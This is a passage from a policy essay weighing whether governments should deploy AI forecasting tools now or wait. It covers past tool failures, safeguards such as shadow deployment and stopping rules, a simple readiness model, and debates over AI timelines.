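First movers don't always keep their advantage. Google Flu Trends and Watson were famous early tools that lost their positions. Official flu figures came out every week, so outsiders could easily show that Google was wrong. Forecasters that answer short-range questions can be checked in a similar way. Forethought is most worried about lock-in for tools that judge what is true in public disputes, since there will never be an official figure to check them against.

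Developers with little money can instead test other people's tools and publish the results. Forethought suggests this as a compromise, because evaluating a tool can be much cheaper than building one. It also wants tools to keep records that outsiders can inspect, so that users can tell which of two rival tools deserves their trust.

### Safeguards and the time they take

A developer or ministry can start early and still protect itself against most of these failures. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each safeguard would have done.

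| Safeguard | Cost in time | Failures it would probably have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | As long as the outcomes take | Epic, Watson for Oncology, Google's 2009 failure |
| Low-stakes use first | A few months | Policy Analysis Market |
| Published error rates | Little, once there are results | Epic, in part |
| Advice without authority | Almost none | None |
| Stopping rule | Hours to write | Google's overestimates after 2011 |
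| Named responsibility | About a day per report | Deloitte |

**Shadow deployment**, which means recording a tool's advice without acting on it, would have tested the sepsis model very quickly. About 100 sepsis cases are enough to measure an AUC of 0.63 to within roughly 0.06, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the figures Epic had reported. The Michigan hospital in the 2026 study had 1,345 cases in four months, or about 100 every nine days. The same kind of test takes a year for a forecaster that answers questions about next year.

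Hospitals need to run a tool in shadow deployment before they rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but they couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Shadow deployment also takes staff time, as when Scottish officials checked an AI's sorting by hand. But it lets a ministry start building a scored record of a weak tool's forecasts with very little risk of embarrassment. Because most staff get no practice in using the forecasts, shadow deployment provides only part of what early use would.

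Starting with low-stakes questions would have helped the Policy Analysis Market most. A market where people bet points on oil prices and election results would have given the senators much less to attack. After some successful forecasts, the designers could have added questions about wars. However, success on easy questions is only weak evidence that a market will succeed on hard ones.

Published error rates would have helped hospitals foresee the sepsis model's errors only if the rates came from similar hospitals. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the threshold score at which the new version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many patients or sent its nurses too many alerts. Publishing errors can also provoke algorithm aversion, but stating the expected error rate beforehand should reduce it.

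Keeping a tool in a purely advisory role wouldn't have prevented any of the five failures. Deloitte's report, the sepsis alerts and Watson's recommendations were all advisory already. An advisory role mainly limits the damage when people notice that the tool is wrong and overrule it.

Stopping rules work best if someone writes them before the tool has supporters. Google could have promised to suspend its flu estimates after ten consecutive weeks of estimates that were too high. The estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, so they would certainly have triggered a suspension. A rule this simple would sometimes suspend a good tool too, because one week's error tends to resemble the last, but a short pause to recalibrate would have done little harm. Australia's Department of Finance applies a similar rule before deployment, postponing any use of AI whose remaining risks it doesn't understand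 well enough. Slovic's students would probably approve of letting outsiders stop a tool.

The easiest fix for Deloitte would have been to make one named person open every source and sign the reference list. That person would almost certainly have caught the invented books. Checking 100 references at five minutes each takes about a day. The firm was always responsible for the report, but that evidently wasn't enough.

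A ministry could combine these safeguards in a staged release. It might run a forecaster in shadow for two months on questions that resolve within weeks, then use it for routine decisions for three months, with a named official and a written stopping rule. This would delay the tool's use in important short-range decisions by about five months. Forecasts about events several years away would have to stay in the shadow stage much longer, or go to ministers with a clear warning that nobody has yet been able to check their accuracy.

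## Comparing deployment now with waiting

A ministry could wait a year for a better forecaster instead of starting with a staged release. Waiting would make an embarrassing failure less likely, but it would leave the ministry a year less to learn how to use the tool before the critical period. The model below compares these two effects. Its numbers are only illustrative, so it can't determine when a government should start, but it helps show which assumptions matter most.

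### A simple model

Suppose the critical period starts T years from now, and the probability that T exceeds t is e^(−t/5). The average wait is then five years, and there is a 33% chance that the period starts in under two.

A ministry that deploys a forecaster now needs two years to reach calibrated reliance. There is also a 30% chance of a public failure, which adds three years. The chance that the ministry is ready in time is:

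0.7 × e^(−0.4) + 0.3 × e^(−1.0) ≈ 0.58

If the ministry waits a year, it gets a better tool that cuts the lead time to 1.5 years and the risk of failure to 10%. It will be ready 2.5 years from now, or 5.5 years from now if there is a failure:

0.9 × e^(−0.5) + 0.1 × e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.58

The two options are equally good. But if the better tool still takes two years to reach reliance, waiting gives a chance of only 0.52, so the ministry should start now.

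All three results come from one formula:

chance of being ready = e^(−(w + L)/m) × (1 − p × (1 − e^(−d/m)))

Here w is the wait before starting, L is the lead time, m is the average time until the critical period, p is the probability of a public failure, and d is the delay a failure adds. With these numbers, cutting the risk of failure from 30% to 10% helps as much as being ready six months sooner. If the ministry waits a year, it starts twelve months later but makes up six of those months through lower risk, so it breaks even only if its lead time also falls by six months.

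The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether lead time shrinks as models improve. Language models speed up tool building and training much more than security approval or the wait for scored results. A department that needs a lot of custom software might save more than six months, but one that spends most of its two years on budget requests and security reviews would save much less.

A second year of waiting is also harder to justify. Once the risk of failure is down to 10%, eliminating it is worth less than three months of delay. The second year would be worthwhile only if it also cut the lead time by about nine months, or half.

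### Changing the date and the cost of failure

The table shows the chance of being ready for different average times until the critical period.

| Average time until the critical period | Start now | Wait a year, lead time falls to 1.5 years | Wait a year, lead time stays at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 years | 28% | 26% | 21% |
| 5 years | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| 10 years | 76% | 76% | 72% |

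If the critical period comes earlier, starting now is favoured, although the chance of success is small whether deployment starts now or later. If the lead time doesn't fall, starting now is better in every row.

The delay caused by a failure matters more than the date. With the average back at five years, if a failure adds only one year, starting now has a 63% chance and waiting has a 60% chance. If the ministry never recovers from a failure, starting now has a 47% chance and waiting has 55%. Epic released a new sepsis model a year after the bad test, and Australia lifted its suspension of McNair after about a year, so three years may be too pessimistic for a field with many buyers, though it may be too optimistic for a government with only one office that could use the tool.

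The tie at 58% also hides large differences between possible dates:

| Critical period starts in | Probability | Ready if started now | Ready if waited a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 2.5 years | 6% | 70% | 0% |
| 2.5 to 5 years | 24% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 to 5.5 years | 4% | 100% | 90% |
| Over 5.5 years | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing between deploying now and waiting makes no difference in two thirds of cases. Deploying now helps mostly within a six-month window, where it helps enormously. A government that was sure it had three or four years should wait for the better tool, but I don't think any government can be that sure.

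### What the model leaves out

The model covers only readiness for the critical period, but a good forecaster would also improve ordinary decisions before then. Counting that benefit favours neither option as much as one might expect, because in the model the ministry can rely on the tool for an average of 2.9 years before the critical period under both options. That average is five years multiplied by the chance of being ready.

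The options do differ in what happens while staff are learning. A ministry that starts now gets some useful answers in the first year and probably acts on some bad ones. Because the options are otherwise tied, even a small net benefit or harm would decide between them. Shadow deployment avoids most of the harm but also gives up most of the benefit.

Other harms are harder to quantify. Vaintrob, who favours gradual adoption, acknowledges that it could make officials less alert to the risks of AI, or make them want more automation than the government can safely handle. Other countries might also see American adoption as a threat and hurry to catch up.

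Readiness also comes in degrees. A ministry that is three months short of calibrated reliance when the critical period starts is much better off than one that has never used a forecaster. If the critical period lasts for years, a ministry that becomes ready late can still use the tool for later decisions. Both points make a long lead time less disastrous than the model implies.

### Pilots that are obsolete before they scale

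With earlier technologies, agencies could plan, test and expand a project over several years and expect the technology to stay much the same. Brookings warns that an AI pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale.

Recent progress makes this quite likely. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, and has reached up to 27 hours. If this continues, the horizon will grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in the two years that the ministry needs to reach reliance. Because the federal budget process starts 18 months ahead, officials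 would have to plan for models with 32 times today's horizon.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. Equal multiples don't always mean equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

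Policy analysis may improve more slowly than programming because it depends more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A ministry may therefore gain less from waiting a year than the time horizons suggest.

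In forecasting, however, the last year has bought a great deal, since AI has almost caught up with the best people.

Specialised tools lose their advantage especially fast. In November Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If a department buys a specialised forecaster, takes a year to get it into use and never updates it, the ordinary chatbot on its staff's computers may be better by then. The contract should require the supplier to keep replacing the underlying model, and the department should check regularly that the forecaster still beats a chatbot.

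### What survives a change of model

A pilot can have lasting benefits even if it becomes obsolete. In the 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden expected much of the work that improves AI forecasts in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years, because either greater computing power would solve the same problems or large companies would solve them better. Finnveden advised developers to avoid such work where they can, but noted that the people who do it may gain skills that help them improve later models faster.

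A ministry's preparations differ in the same way:

| Preparation | When the model changes |
|---|---|
| Scoring system | Survives, along with its questions, outcomes and human scores |
| Contract | Survives if it covers a service and not one version |
| Trained staff | Keep most of their skills, if they stay |
| Habit of asking for probabilities | Survives |
| Security authorisation | May need reassessment |
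| Knowledge of where the tool fails | Partly out of date |
| Scored record of the old model | Becomes a standard for the new one to match |
| Instructions and code written around one model's weaknesses | Mostly obsolete |

Most of what survives a change of model concerns the ministry itself. An official who has learned to ask "how likely?" and write down the answer can do the same with any model, or with a human adviser. The ministry can build that habit with a weak forecaster as well as a good one.

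Staff may be less durable than the table suggests, because an election can undo more of a ministry's preparation than a new model does. According to Brookings, a hiring drive under President Biden was expected to add about 250 people with AI and related skills to the US government by summer 2024, and 500 more over the following year. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Recent recruits were easier to dismiss because they were still on probation, which can last up to three years, and it is unclear how many of them left. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

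Some preparation has to start early because AI can't do much to speed it up. Forethought suggests collecting people's judgements about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' internal discussions so that developers can later train AI on them. Finnveden makes a similar point about experiments on how people use AI advice. Developers may be able to test a future model on past events, but officials will already know how those events turned out. If a ministry wants to know whether AI advice improves its officials' forecasts of events in 2027, it has to collect those forecasts before the events happen.

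None of this work requires a minister to act on a weak tool's advice, so a ministry can do it while waiting for a better one. Suppose it spends the year on the contract, the scoring system and staff training, and this cuts the remaining lead time from 1.5 years to one. Its chance of being ready is then:

0.9 × e^(−0.4) + 0.1 × e^(−1.0) ≈ 0.64

This is better than either deploying now or waiting idly. A staged release starting now is also slightly better than the original options. If it adds five months to the two-year lead time and cuts the risk of failure to 10%, the chance is 0.59.

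### If the critical period is very near

Some forecasters would consider an average of five years far too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

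If the critical period starts no later than that, the average in the model has to fall to 1–2.5 years to match their figures. A ministry that starts now would then have a 10–36% chance of being ready, compared with 7–34% for one that waits a year.

Their forecast rests largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

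Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. Even then, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster. If progress held steady at that faster rate, a ministry would have more time to prepare after the critical period began than if progress kept accelerating.

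*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such forecasts rely too much on tidy test tasks. Naam compared estimates based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI's data implied and 41 times what Google's implied. Two objections are that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which hasn't published such detailed data, may be far ahead. If Naam is right, governments have more time, but an AI forecaster may also do worse on a ministry's messy questions than its test scores suggest.

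Todd found that people would have done well over the past 18 months to assume that whatever AI company leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. Applying the same adjustment to a one-year forecast gives a range of one to three years. A ministry that starts now with a two-year lead time might or might not be in time, because two years is in the middle of that range.

Governments can't count on a clear warning that the critical period is close, because forecasts change so quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's date for the automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but by November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Governments that wait until most forecasters agree that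 the critical period is close may have too little time left.

If the critical period begins in mid-2027, general deployment in government will fail. Even a department that got access in three months and completed a five-month staged release would not finish until August, and it would have tested the forecaster only on short-range questions. But a small group of heavy users might be ready in time. If the average time left is one year, a team with a lead time of six months has a 43% chance of being ready, compared with 10% for the ministry, even if both have the same risk of failure.

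This is the best case for Vaintrob's emergency teams. They could join an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US law that lets agencies borrow staff from outside the federal government. Vaintrob also proposes that outsiders test the leading tools continuously, so that officials who have to buy one quickly know which to choose. The safeguards would have to be simple, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

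A ministry that relies on an emergency team has to trust people instead of a tool, and that trust isn't necessarily quicker to earn. A minister who first meets the team during a crisis has little reason to believe it. The team could reduce this problem by running a few exercises with the ministry's senior staff beforehand, which would take days rather than years.

If a government never catches up, Vaintrob suggests building capacity elsewhere, for example through independent evaluators, institutions in other countries and direct work with AI companies on safety.

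### Starting in AI companies or in governments

Finnveden tentatively prefers to start in AI companies, partly because developers build better tools when they work closely with users. The companies may also keep their best models to themselves for a time, which would leave outside developers unable to compete. In that case, Finnveden wants people inside the companies to be working on epistemic AI already. Developers who stay outside could still consult the companies and try to impress them, hoping to get access to unreleased models or inspire similar projects.

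Finnveden calls the idea of leaving governments until later a "weakly held guess" and would welcome an earlier attempt by someone who knows governments well.

In the model, starting with companies delays the ministry by a year. If developers learn enough in that year to cut the ministry's lead time to 1.5 years and its risk of failure to 10%, its chance of being ready stays at 58%, and the companies have had the tool in the meantime. If nothing the developers learn carries over to the ministry, its chance falls to 47%.

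Perhaps not much would carry over. Pizza shops with different owners didn't learn from each other, and AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could help other AI developers. A company might be just as reluctant to explain how its leaders use forecasts to plan their next model.

Deploying the tools only in companies at first would also give companies an advantage over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Vaintrob points out that a constant delay produces a growing gap if AI progress accelerates. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

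If the critical period is only a year or two away, I would still put most of the developers' effort into AI companies, because few governments could be ready in time. But governments should start preparing at the same time, since contracts, scoring systems and staff training mostly take officials' time rather than developers'. The first government users should probably be a small team in an office that tests or regulates advanced AI, since that office will have to judge what the companies say about their own models.
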